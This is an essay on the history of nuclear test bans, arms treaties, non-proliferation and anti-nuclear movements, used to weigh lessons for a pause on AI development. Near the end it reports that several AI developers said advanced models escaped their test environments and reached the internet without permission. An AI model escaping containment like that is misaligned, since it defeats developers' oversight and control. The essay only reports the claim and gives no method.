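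Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing brought less than he wanted. But in July 1986 he let American seismologists set up instruments around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which his predecessors had refused for decades. A month later the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took another six years to agree to a halt, and an October 1992 law then stopped American testing and required the government to negotiate a full ban.

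von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet openness with a dramatic effect on the House. They were involved in arranging it, so they may overrate its influence. By 1992 the Soviet Union had also ceased to exist, which made American tests much harder to justify.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. It has never entered into force because nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, haven't done so. Even so, von Hippel and colleagues note that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has kept to it since 1998. The Trump administrations accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but von Hippel and colleagues say that the charge against Russia came without evidence and that the seismic evidence about China is ambiguous.

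A full test ban favours whichever country is already ahead. American weapons designers have data from more than a thousand explosions, while a newcomer has none. A limit on developing new weapons can therefore preserve a lead if the follower has to obey it too. People who fear that any limit gives a rival the advantage tend to overlook this.

### Limiting missiles while warheads multiplied

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles for the first time. The agreement, called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. Satellites could count launchers, which made them convenient to limit.

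The Soviet Union ended up with more launchers than the United States. It had about 1,600 silos, counting those under construction, against 1,054 American ones. It could also build up to 950 submarine tubes, against 710 for the United States. Senator Henry Jackson thought this was a dangerous concession and persuaded Congress to ask that later treaties not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union.

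Launchers were a poor measure of strength, though. The agreement did not limit bombers, in which the Americans were well ahead, or MIRVs, a new American technology that let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Before 1970, each of the 1,000 silos for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, held a missile with one warhead. By 1975, 550 of the silos held missiles with three warheads each, which brought the total for all 1,000 to 2,100. The Soviet Union followed with the SS-18, a much larger missile that could carry ten warheads. Its 308 SS-18 silos could eventually hold more than 3,000 warheads.

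| US government estimates | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| American strategic warheads and bombs | 5,700 | 9,200 |
| Soviet strategic warheads and bombs | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| American lead in numbers | 3,200 | 4,200 |
| American weapons for each Soviet one | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The two countries kept to the launcher freeze while adding about 6,000 warheads and bombs between them. It is hard to say which gained, because the American lead grew in absolute numbers but shrank as a ratio.

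SALT I's freeze on missile launchers may have slightly sped up the deployment of missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), but it didn't start it. The United States had begun deploying them in 1970, two years before the agreement, and had strong military reasons to continue. MIRVs did make crises more dangerous. An attacker with ten warheads on one missile could hope to destroy several enemy silos for each missile it fired, so both sides had more reason to shoot first. Many critics treat SALT I as a limit that backfired, but it is much fairer to blame the negotiators for failing to limit MIRVs.

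The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. The American proposal would have banned flight tests, which the United States had largely completed and the Soviet Union had not. It also required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet proposal would have banned production but allowed tests, so Soviet engineers could have caught up. As in 1946, each government proposed terms that suited its own position, and they did not agree on a ban. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American side of the negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world full of MIRVs would be like.

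The United States and the Soviet Union also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, which strictly limited missile defences. Each hoped that if neither could block an attack, neither would need to keep adding missiles to get through. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar in the middle of Siberia. The treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outwards. An American delegation that visited in 1987 found that it was an early-warning radar, unsuitable for directing a battle. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began to tear the radar down. The radar was too big to hide, and building it gained the Soviet Union almost nothing. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

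### Treaties that removed weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than a freeze by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union agreed to give up more than twice as many as the United States partly because the American missiles in western Europe could reach its territory in minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach the American mainland.

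Even this treaty had gaps. It didn't require either country to destroy the warheads it took off the missiles. A Reagan official explained to the Senate that checking their destruction would have been too intrusive. The treaty also exempted missiles at sea. American sea-launched cruise missiles could easily reach Moscow from the waters around Europe, and American negotiators refused to include them in later limits.

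The treaty's exclusion of China is the sceptics' best evidence in the nuclear record. China built a large force of the kind of missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told senators that over 90% of China's land-based missiles would break the treaty if China were a member. Two years later the United States withdrew, formally over a forbidden Russian missile, though American officials also complained about China.

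In this case, a treaty between two rivals helped a third country, China, that it did not bind. China's gain took about three decades, and the United States could offset part of it with missiles on ships and aircraft. China would also have wanted the missiles the treaty banned for a war over Taiwan, whatever the superpowers had agreed. But the treaty removed a class of weapons that both sides considered especially likely to start a war in Europe. Most historians would call that a good deal in 1987, even if it had become a worse one by 2019.

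In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Each had declared a little over 10,000 strategic warheads, and the treaty limited each to 6,000 under its own counting rules. New START, in force from 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. Both treaties set equal limits, so neither country gained a formal advantage, although New START did not cover Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons.

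These treaties, too, mainly concerned weapons on missiles and bombers. A separate deal covered the uranium inside many Soviet warheads. At a 1991 workshop, Thomas Neff, a physicist who studied uranium markets, suggested that Moscow dilute its bomb uranium and sell it as reactor fuel. From 1993 to 2013, 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads supplied about half the fuel used in American nuclear power plants, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion. Both sides gained, which may be why the deal lasted through two decades of changing relations.

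Stockpiles fell steeply in these years, though the end of the Cold War was a major reason. Limits are easy to keep when both governments want them, so START's good record is weaker evidence about what a treaty can do between determined rivals.

The limits ended after those relations worsened. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Binding limits on strategic arsenals had lapsed before, when SALT I expired in 1977, although UA.News reports that the president of the General Assembly described 2026 as the first time since 1972 without them. The United States never ratified SALT I's successor, SALT II, but for several years after the lapse both governments largely kept to the limits by choice. An expired limit can therefore restrain rivals for a while if each expects the other to respect it, but that expectation is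 weaker in 2026, when China is building up its arsenal outside any such arrangement.

### Stopping the spread of the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states. All other members promise never to acquire the bomb and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from those five to negotiate disarmament.

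*The Perils of Pausing AI*, published by the conservative news site *Washington Free Beacon*, uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty to argue against pausing AI. It says that the world had five recognised nuclear-armed states when countries ratified the treaty, and that four more have since acquired the bomb. It argues that American power did far more than the treaty to stop the spread, because most American allies held back when they trusted the United States to defend them. By its account, Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are now considering the bomb for the same reason.

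Of the four countries that raised the number of nuclear-armed states from five to nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and most historians think Israel had its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed. Of the about 190 countries that have joined, only North Korea went on to acquire nuclear weapons. It announced its withdrawal in 2003, which the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

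That figure makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because countries determined to have the bomb could stay out. Iraq and Libya joined and then ran secret weapons programmes. The sceptics are right that the treaty couldn't stop a government that had decided to build the bomb and was willing to pay for it.

Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty compare the number of countries with nuclear weapons to what people expected. In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the prospect that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. More than six decades later, nine do. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined, and gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

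The contrast with Kennedy's forecast is weaker evidence for the treaty's effect than it seems. He was arguing for a test ban at the time and had reason to stress the danger. His forecast also describes a world without the treaty or many of the other things that held countries back, including American guarantees, the expense of a weapons programme and the fear of provoking a neighbour. The difference between 25 and nine reflects all of these, plus any error in the forecast.

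The American promise of defence explains quite well why West Germany and Japan did not build nuclear weapons, but it explains Sweden and Switzerland much less well. Both were neutral, had no formal American promise to defend them, and had explored building a bomb before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In South Korea, a guarantee alone was not enough. The country started a secret weapons programme in the 1970s despite having American troops on its soil, then gave it up under heavy pressure from Washington and ratified the treaty in 1975.

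American guarantees and the treaty also reinforced each other. A guarantee reduced a country's need for the bomb, and the treaty gave it some assurance that its neighbours weren't building one. Treaty inspections could alert Washington to a secret programme early enough for it to apply pressure. Both probably mattered, and nobody has found a convincing way to measure how much each contributed. Even if the *Free Beacon* is right that guarantees account for nearly all of the restraint, that would mean the treaty achieved little, not that it made the spread of weapons worse.

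Atoms for Peace, a programme that came before the treaty, did make the spread of nuclear weapons worse. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and under it the United States shared nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. The programme led to the creation in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the authority Baruch had proposed. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that France, India and Pakistan received peaceful assistance and later turned their programmes to weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

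This is the clearest backfire in the nuclear record. It came from sharing a technology in exchange for promises that no one could reliably check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept this bargain but added systematic inspections.

### How often the balance shifted

Governments sign agreements that they expect to leave them no worse off, so the agreements that took effect are not a random sample of those proposed. The proposals that would have shifted power the most, such as the two plans of 1946, failed because the side that stood to lose could refuse. This helps explain why treaties in force so rarely upset the balance of power. It also helps explain why so many were narrow, since negotiators got agreement by leaving out whatever one side most wanted to keep. In the table, a shift means a change in the balance of power between the main rivals, compared with having no agreement.

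| Case | Was the aim met? | Did the balance shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch and Gromyko plans, 1946 | No, neither took effect | No, though each plan favoured its author |
| Prohibition treaty, 2017 | No, no nuclear-armed state has joined | No |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | For under three years, then tests rebounded | Slightly towards the Soviet Union, for some months |
| Ban on tests except underground, 1963 | Met for fallout, displaced for weapons development | Very little |
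| Soviet test halt, 1985–86 | Partly, the United States stopped only in 1992 | No visible shift |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Mostly, though not legally in force | Slightly towards countries with the most test data |
| SALT I, 1972 | Met for launchers, displaced to warheads | Depends on the measure |
| INF, 1987–2019 | Met for land-based missiles | Towards China, over decades |
| START and New START, 1991–2026 | Met until relations broke down | Very little between the two members |
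| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1970 | Partly, nine armed states and not 15 to 25 | Towards the five recognised states, by design |

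## Did the movements against nuclear weapons and nuclear power help or harm?

Governments signed the nuclear treaties after millions of people had marched and voted for limits on the bomb. In the forum exchange about pausing AI, one participant had hoped that many separate groups pushing to slow AI would produce some decent policies. Another replied that the anti-nuclear movement had worked roughly like that and had done a lot of harm, because "the things that could be stopped were the good ones", meaning nuclear power, which emits very little carbon dioxide. The first participant answered that the world has about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as in 1986. If the movement contributed to that drop, it probably did more good than harm, although the Soviet collapse probably mattered more.

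The two were partly talking about different campaigns. The movements against nuclear power and nuclear weapons shared members and sometimes organisations. One American coalition, Mobilization for Survival, wanted a three-year moratorium on both. But the largest American campaign of the period, the nuclear freeze, was only about weapons.

### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, published a four-page appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, others had suggested a freeze before her, including President Johnson in the 1960s. A Quaker organisation had called for the United States to freeze alone. Forsberg's version would have bound both superpowers, so she had an answer for people who feared that a freeze would help the Soviets.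 Voters could also understand it without knowing anything about missiles.

Activists in western Massachusetts collected 12,000 signatures to put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in that election promising a military build-up, yet the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 local communities he carried. In March 1982, about 180 Vermont town meetings voted on the freeze, and nearly nine in ten approved it. On 12 June, close to a million people rallied for it in New York's Central Park. It was the largest political demonstration the country had seen.

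A Newsweek poll that spring found 60% in favour of a freeze, although 43% had never heard of the campaign. Support held up at the ballot box. More than 18 million Americans voted on freeze proposals in 1982 and 60% voted yes, according to an essay by the campaigner David Cortright for the Kroc Institute, a peace-studies centre at the University of Notre Dame. Arizona was the only state to vote no. Maar counts nine states that held a vote and Cortright ten, probably because Wisconsin voted in September, before the others.

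These votes were not binding, so voters risked little by supporting the freeze. The result was also much closer in California, where the freeze won by 52% to 48%. Opponents there ran television adverts claiming that the Soviets would cheat and that no one could verify a freeze. The main American trade-union federation declined to endorse the measure because it wanted the Senate to ratify the SALT II treaty first.

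Congress was harder to win over. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by a wide margin in May 1983. By then the resolution was nonbinding and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Within weeks, Congress approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile of the kind a freeze would have stopped. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to argue for trusting Moscow, and the Senate rejected the resolution that autumn.

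Maar blames politicians who used the movement's popularity and weakened its demand. The campaign also made it easier for them to do so. It spent about $2 million on advertising in California, and one activist complained that it had neglected the local networks that could get a hundred letters sent to a congressman at short notice. In the 1984 election, the freeze campaign's political arm worked against Reagan, who won 49 states.

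### Would a freeze have locked in a Soviet advantage?

The Reagan administration argued that a nuclear freeze would preserve Soviet advantages. In 1982 the Soviet Union had already deployed SS-20 missiles that could hit western Europe, while the missiles NATO planned in response weren't due until late 1983. The Soviets also led in large land-based missiles. Reagan told evangelical leaders in March 1983 that freezing forces at current levels would leave the Soviets with no reason to negotiate seriously.

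This was weak as a claim about the overall balance. The United States entered the 1980s with many more strategic warheads and bombs than the Soviet Union, and the Soviets had not overtaken it by 1982. A freeze would also have halted every new Soviet weapon.

The administration's case was much stronger on missiles in Europe. The 1987 INF Treaty got rid of the Soviet SS-20s in exchange for the removal of NATO missiles that a 1982 freeze would have kept out of Europe. Under a freeze, Soviet leaders would have had less to gain from giving up the SS-20s. But Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks when the NATO missiles arrived, and the following months were among the tensest of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev might also have scrapped the SS-20s without the trade.

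So it is quite possible that the freeze would have been a mediocre treaty and that the campaign for it still did good. People miss this when they judge a movement only by its official demand, or when they infer from its good influence that the demand was sound.

### What the White House papers show

Maar used files in Reagan's presidential library to trace the White House's response to the freeze movement. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important "national security opportunity and challenge". That month another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that neutralising the movement would be extremely difficult. He advised colleagues not to mock its supporters, and to counter it through the media with help from allies in think tanks. White House staff set up an anti-freeze group, lobbied against the state referendums and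 discussed using the word "freeze" for the president's own proposals.

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous summer, partly as an effective reply to the freeze campaign. Maar concludes that the plan took away the movement's momentum, because Reagan could now also promise to end the nuclear threat. If the freeze campaign helped cause a new weapons programme, that counts against the campaign. But Reagan had been interested in missile defence before he became president, and nobody built the shield.

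Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed policy as well as speeches. Maar argues that it forced a reluctant administration to take arms control seriously or risk losing votes, but J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson think it had little influence. Others credit Reagan's own genuine hatred of nuclear weapons. The memos are excellent evidence that Reagan's staff were worried, but weaker evidence that he changed course, since most of them deal with speeches, newspaper articles and talk shows.

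A remark Reagan made in 1983 to his secretary of state, George Shultz, is more telling. He said that if arms control remained a hot issue, perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Cortright adds that Reagan softened his language before Gorbachev took office in March 1985, so Gorbachev can't be the reason. But there are other possible reasons. Reagan was running for re-election, and in late 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which left him "greatly depressed".

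Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, explains why the question is hard to settle. Officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them on national security, so their memoirs understate the effect. Activists usually ask for far more than they get, so they tend to overlook their successes. Meyer therefore looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without a movement. He counts the return to arms control in the early 1980s as one, and argues that it gave Gorbachev room to pursue reforms at home. The first claim seems fairly likely, but the second is much more speculative because Gorbachev also had a failing economy to worry about.

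Meyer also says that once a government opens talks, people conclude that somebody is handling the problem and stop marching, even if the arms race continues.

### Why there are fewer warheads

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count, estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026. That is a fall of 83%, or nearly sixfold, so the participant in the forum exchange had the number right. About 2,400 of the remaining warheads are retired and waiting to be dismantled.

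The timing and location of the cuts both count against protest as the main cause. Most of the fall in warhead numbers came in the 1990s, years after the freeze campaign had faded and merged with another group. More than half of the global reduction came from the Soviet and later Russian arsenal, which fell from at least 40,000 warheads in 1986 to about 5,400 now, and American marchers had no direct influence over that arsenal.

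The end of the Cold War explains more of the reduction in nuclear weapons than anything else. It removed the main reason for keeping so many, and the Russian government could no longer afford them. But leaders still had to choose to make the cuts. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev made similar promises about a week later. These pledges affected thousands of warheads and were made without a treaty or inspectors. The treaties then limited long-range weapons and let each side check that the other was complying.

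Scientists made some of these choices easier. Von Hippel and colleagues describe how Soviet physicists studied Reagan's missile shield and advised their government not to build its own, since cheap countermeasures would defeat it. Their advice may have spared both countries another arms race. In 1989 Soviet and American physicists took radiation detectors to a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to see whether they could detect the nuclear warheads on board. A detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from 70 metres away, although American negotiators had argued that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive inspections. Von Hippel and his two colleagues are physicists themselves and have reason to stress the role of scientists, but even they give Gorbachev most of the credit for the cuts.

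Public pressure probably explains the total number of warheads less well than any of these factors. It is a more plausible explanation for the change in American policy before 1985 and the end of American testing in 1992.

The decline in warheads may soon end. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects the total to start rising because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. Kristensen works on both warhead counts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

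### Did protest stop nuclear power?

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply about 56% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied roughly 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor whose construction began after 1978 produced power until 2023, when one opened in Georgia.

If the 1973 forecast had come true and the extra reactors had replaced only coal, American carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 would have been about 1.3 billion tonnes lower. That is more than half of what the country's power stations emitted that year. The 1.3 billion figure is an upper limit on the damage, and protesters are responsible for only part of it.

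The order of events suggests that protesters played a fairly small part in the decline of nuclear power in the United States. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but this slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed the plants. High interest rates then made slow projects extremely expensive. The first mass arrests at a reactor site, at Seabrook in New Hampshire, came in 1977, when utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors.

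Regulation had a larger effect, and protesters contributed to it. Environmental groups won a 1971 court case that forced the government to review the environmental effects of each reactor, and after Three Mile Island regulators ordered changes to plants that were already half built. But MIT researchers traced more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Safety rules account for some of those expenses, and poor management for others. France also had large protests, one of them fatal, but still came to get about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors.

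Protesters did stop some plants. A Long Island utility finished the Shoreham reactor at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially, because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against opening a completed reactor.

### What Germany lost by closing its reactors

Germany offers the strongest support for the charge that the movement did harm. Opponents of nuclear power helped found the Green party in 1980, and a coalition that included the Greens decided around 2000 to phase out reactors. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, a decision worth an estimated €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Merkel faced huge protests and a state election that the Greens were about to win, and she reversed the extension within days. Germany shut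 eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last three in April 2023. The accident contributed to the phase-out, but countries without such a strong movement mostly kept their reactors.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. They used past data on German power plants to predict which ones would have run without the phase-out, then compared that with what happened up to 2017. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In the 2019 version of their study, they estimated that air pollution from the additional coal killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. In the published version, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, which they still estimated to be more than the phase-out saved in accident risk and nuclear waste.

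Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated that if Germany and Japan had cut fossil fuels instead of nuclear power after Fukushima, they could have avoided 28,000 deaths and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017. Their numbers are larger partly because they assumed that the governments would have made a good decision instead of a bad one.

Defenders of the phase-out point out that German coal power fell by about half between 2010 and 2023, as wind and solar grew by more than nuclear shrank. The coalition that planned the phase-out also passed a law in 2000 that paid generous prices for renewable electricity, and German demand helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. The benefits of cheap solar power could easily exceed the losses from closing the reactors. But Germany could have subsidised solar panels and kept its reactors, so this is a better defence of the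 movement than of the closures.

Nuclear power was not purely beneficial, because a reactor supplied for peaceful use can help a country build weapons, as India's first test showed. Opposition to exporting reactors may therefore have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but this does not justify closing reactors in Germany.

Weighing the help against the harm is harder than either side of the forum exchange suggested. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If the campaigns against nuclear weapons lowered the chance of one by one in 100,000 per year, they saved 1,000 lives a year on average, about as many as were lost to the German phase-out by the 2019 estimate. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small. It is reasonable to think the movement did good overall, but the evidence for the harm is much firmer than the evidence for the help.

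### What protesters can reach

The critic in the exchange also had a theory that campaigners can stop things that are visible, close to home and under their own government's control, and that these may not be the most dangerous things. For example, neighbours could oppose a nearby reactor at a planning hearing, but they had no similar way to oppose a Soviet missile.

The MX missile fits the theory indirectly. The Air Force planned to move 200 of them among thousands of shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that Soviet planners would not know where to aim. Local people objected to losing the land, and the government dropped the scheme. Cortright credits campaigners with helping to end it and to cut the number of missiles to 50, which meant 1,500 fewer warheads. But campaigners probably also made each remaining missile more dangerous. The 50 went into fixed silos, where they were easier targets,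 and a country that could lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early.

Campaigners also stopped a harmless experiment in Sweden. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon there to test equipment for a study of reflecting sunlight away from Earth. The flight would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected along with environmental groups, and Harvard's advisers called off the flight.

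Kazakhstan is a good counterexample. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a movement against Soviet nuclear tests there, and that year the authorities cancelled 11 of 18 planned tests. The test site closed in 1991. Its explosions were visible and local, but they were also part of the arms race. The theory describes which targets protesters can reach, but those targets aren't always the wrong ones.

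Research on how much protest matters is limited. One researcher, who had joined AI protests himself, spent a few hours on each of several campaigns and guessed how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome. His guesses were 30 to 60 percentage points for the Swedish balloon, 10 to 30 for the German phase-out, and 5 to 15 for the nuclear treaties that followed the freeze. This pattern fits the critic's theory, but the numbers are guesses, and he mostly chose campaigns whose targets were stopped.

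A reader also found that his method mistakenly treated each outcome as certain once people protested, because it had happened. If a treaty had a 40% chance without protest and a 50% chance with it, protest added 10 percentage points, but his original method would have given 60 (100 minus 40).

### How to tell whether AI campaigns have the same problem

AI campaigners are already tempted by easier targets. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that conditional demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can rally only so many people, whereas anger at those executives spreads much further. The nuclear freeze campaign partly counters this argument, since its demand was just as conditional and it drew a million people to one rally. But Americans in 1982 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and there are no comparable pictures for superintelligence.

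If the critic's theory holds for AI, campaigns will mostly stop things that have little effect on how fast frontier models improve. Blocked data centres would be one test. Refusals by local councils are weak evidence of a slowdown, because a company can build in the next state. It is more useful to compare the total compute available for training a few years later with what companies had planned. If the two are close, the campaign has failed to slow AI, but it has backfired only if the chips ended up with less careful developers.

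Public products are another easy target for a campaign, because voters see chatbots but not the models that companies use in-house. A law that only delayed releases would look like a victory even if internal work carried on at the same speed. To tell whether that work had slowed, a regulator would need to know when each company finished training a model as well as when it released it.

Legislators' votes would also be evidence. In 1983 many House members voted for a nuclear freeze and then for the MX missile. AI campaigners will have the same problem if politicians who win elections by opposing data centres then vote against limits on training. If most of them vote for such limits, a popular local cause will have helped to pass the less popular rule that pause advocates want.

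## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI hold?

How much the nuclear record can teach us about an AI pause depends on how alike the two technologies are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Officials make the comparison too. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

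A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in Russian, argues that the comparison makes nuclear control look more successful than it was. Treaties did less to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons than their supporters suppose. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian weapons programmes, and Taiwan gave up its programme under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs after they became democracies and began to cooperate with their neighbours.

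This is a good argument against copying nuclear institutions and expecting them to work by themselves, but a weaker one against a shared pause, because much of the history in the essay is about powerful countries pressing weaker ones to hold back. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so they could also press other countries to hold back if they agreed to, though getting them to agree is the harder problem.

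### Seven features compared

| Feature | Main difference | Effect on an AI pause, compared with nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Chips are easier to buy or smuggle than bomb material | Harder, especially after a few years |
| Builders | Companies build AI, governments build bombs | Easier to enforce at home, harder to pass |
| Civilian value | Nearly every industry can use AI | Harder |
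| Copying | Anyone who has a finished model's files can copy it | Harder once a model exists |
| Visible harm | AI's worst dangers are still abstract | Harder |
| Demonstration | AI has had no Hiroshima | Harder to win support, but nobody has to disarm |
| Speed of change | AI changes within months | Harder |

#### Scarce inputs

A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent. The paper describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Advanced chips come closest, since Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But smugglers already bring these chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their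 own, and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

That is probably right in the long run, but it leaves out how many chips it takes to train a frontier model. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. By a rough calculation, training Grok 3 would have taken 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips a little over three months. A few hundred smuggled chips would be far too few, but smugglers have moved many more than that. If one company held all the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, it could in theory repeat the Grok 3 run in about two weeks.

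*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank. It cites estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. That hold could support a two-year pause but not a permanent ban.

#### Who builds it

Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies build most frontier AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes this as a difficulty because the companies have strong commercial motives and move faster than regulators.

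Because companies develop frontier AI, a pause would in one way be easier to enforce than a nuclear treaty. An American court can punish a company that ignores a law, but no court could make the Soviet army obey a treaty. The law would also apply to few companies. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, counts about five leading American developers. The difficulty is passing the law over the objections of very rich companies. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

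This advantage would shrink if governments took over AI development. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Under such a programme, a pause would have to restrain the government's own work, as nuclear treaties did.

#### Civilian value

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers points out, while AI is useful almost everywhere. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its reactors, but it can't as easily give up dangerous AI models and keep useful ones, because the same model may write software for a hospital and help someone attack that hospital.

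A pause therefore deprives people of more than a ban on nuclear weapons does, but they lose only what the next models would have added, and only while the pause lasts.

Civilian value also gives governments something to trade. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed that only countries with good enough domestic regulation should have powerful chips. His proposal resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

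#### Copying

A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, stresses that people can copy, move and adapt AI models. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and according to the essay, there is "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world.

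Copying is a serious problem for rules about who may have a model, but nobody can copy a model that hasn't been trained. This favours stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model over trying to control it later. A pause would still require protecting existing models from theft, though a country that stole one would need plenty of chips to use it widely.

#### Visible harm and a first demonstration

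The first UN proposals for controlling the bomb came less than a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that AI has had no comparable event. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed Washington, but they were remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage, so according to the essay they probably won't produce lasting political pressure.

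*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns against treating AI as a threat of sudden destruction, like a nuclear attack. It argues that this encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Its title suggests nuclear winter, the slow cooling that might follow a nuclear war, as a better comparison. Slow harm is harder to campaign against, although most Americans already think AI is moving too fast.

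Waiting for a disaster to demonstrate AI's dangers would be a poor strategy for advocates of a pause. Hiroshima frightened people, but it also showed every government what the bomb could do, and Stalin began his crash programme that month. An AI disaster might likewise spur governments to speed up development if it looked like a weapon working well, but it would be more likely to lead to a pause if it showed developers losing control.

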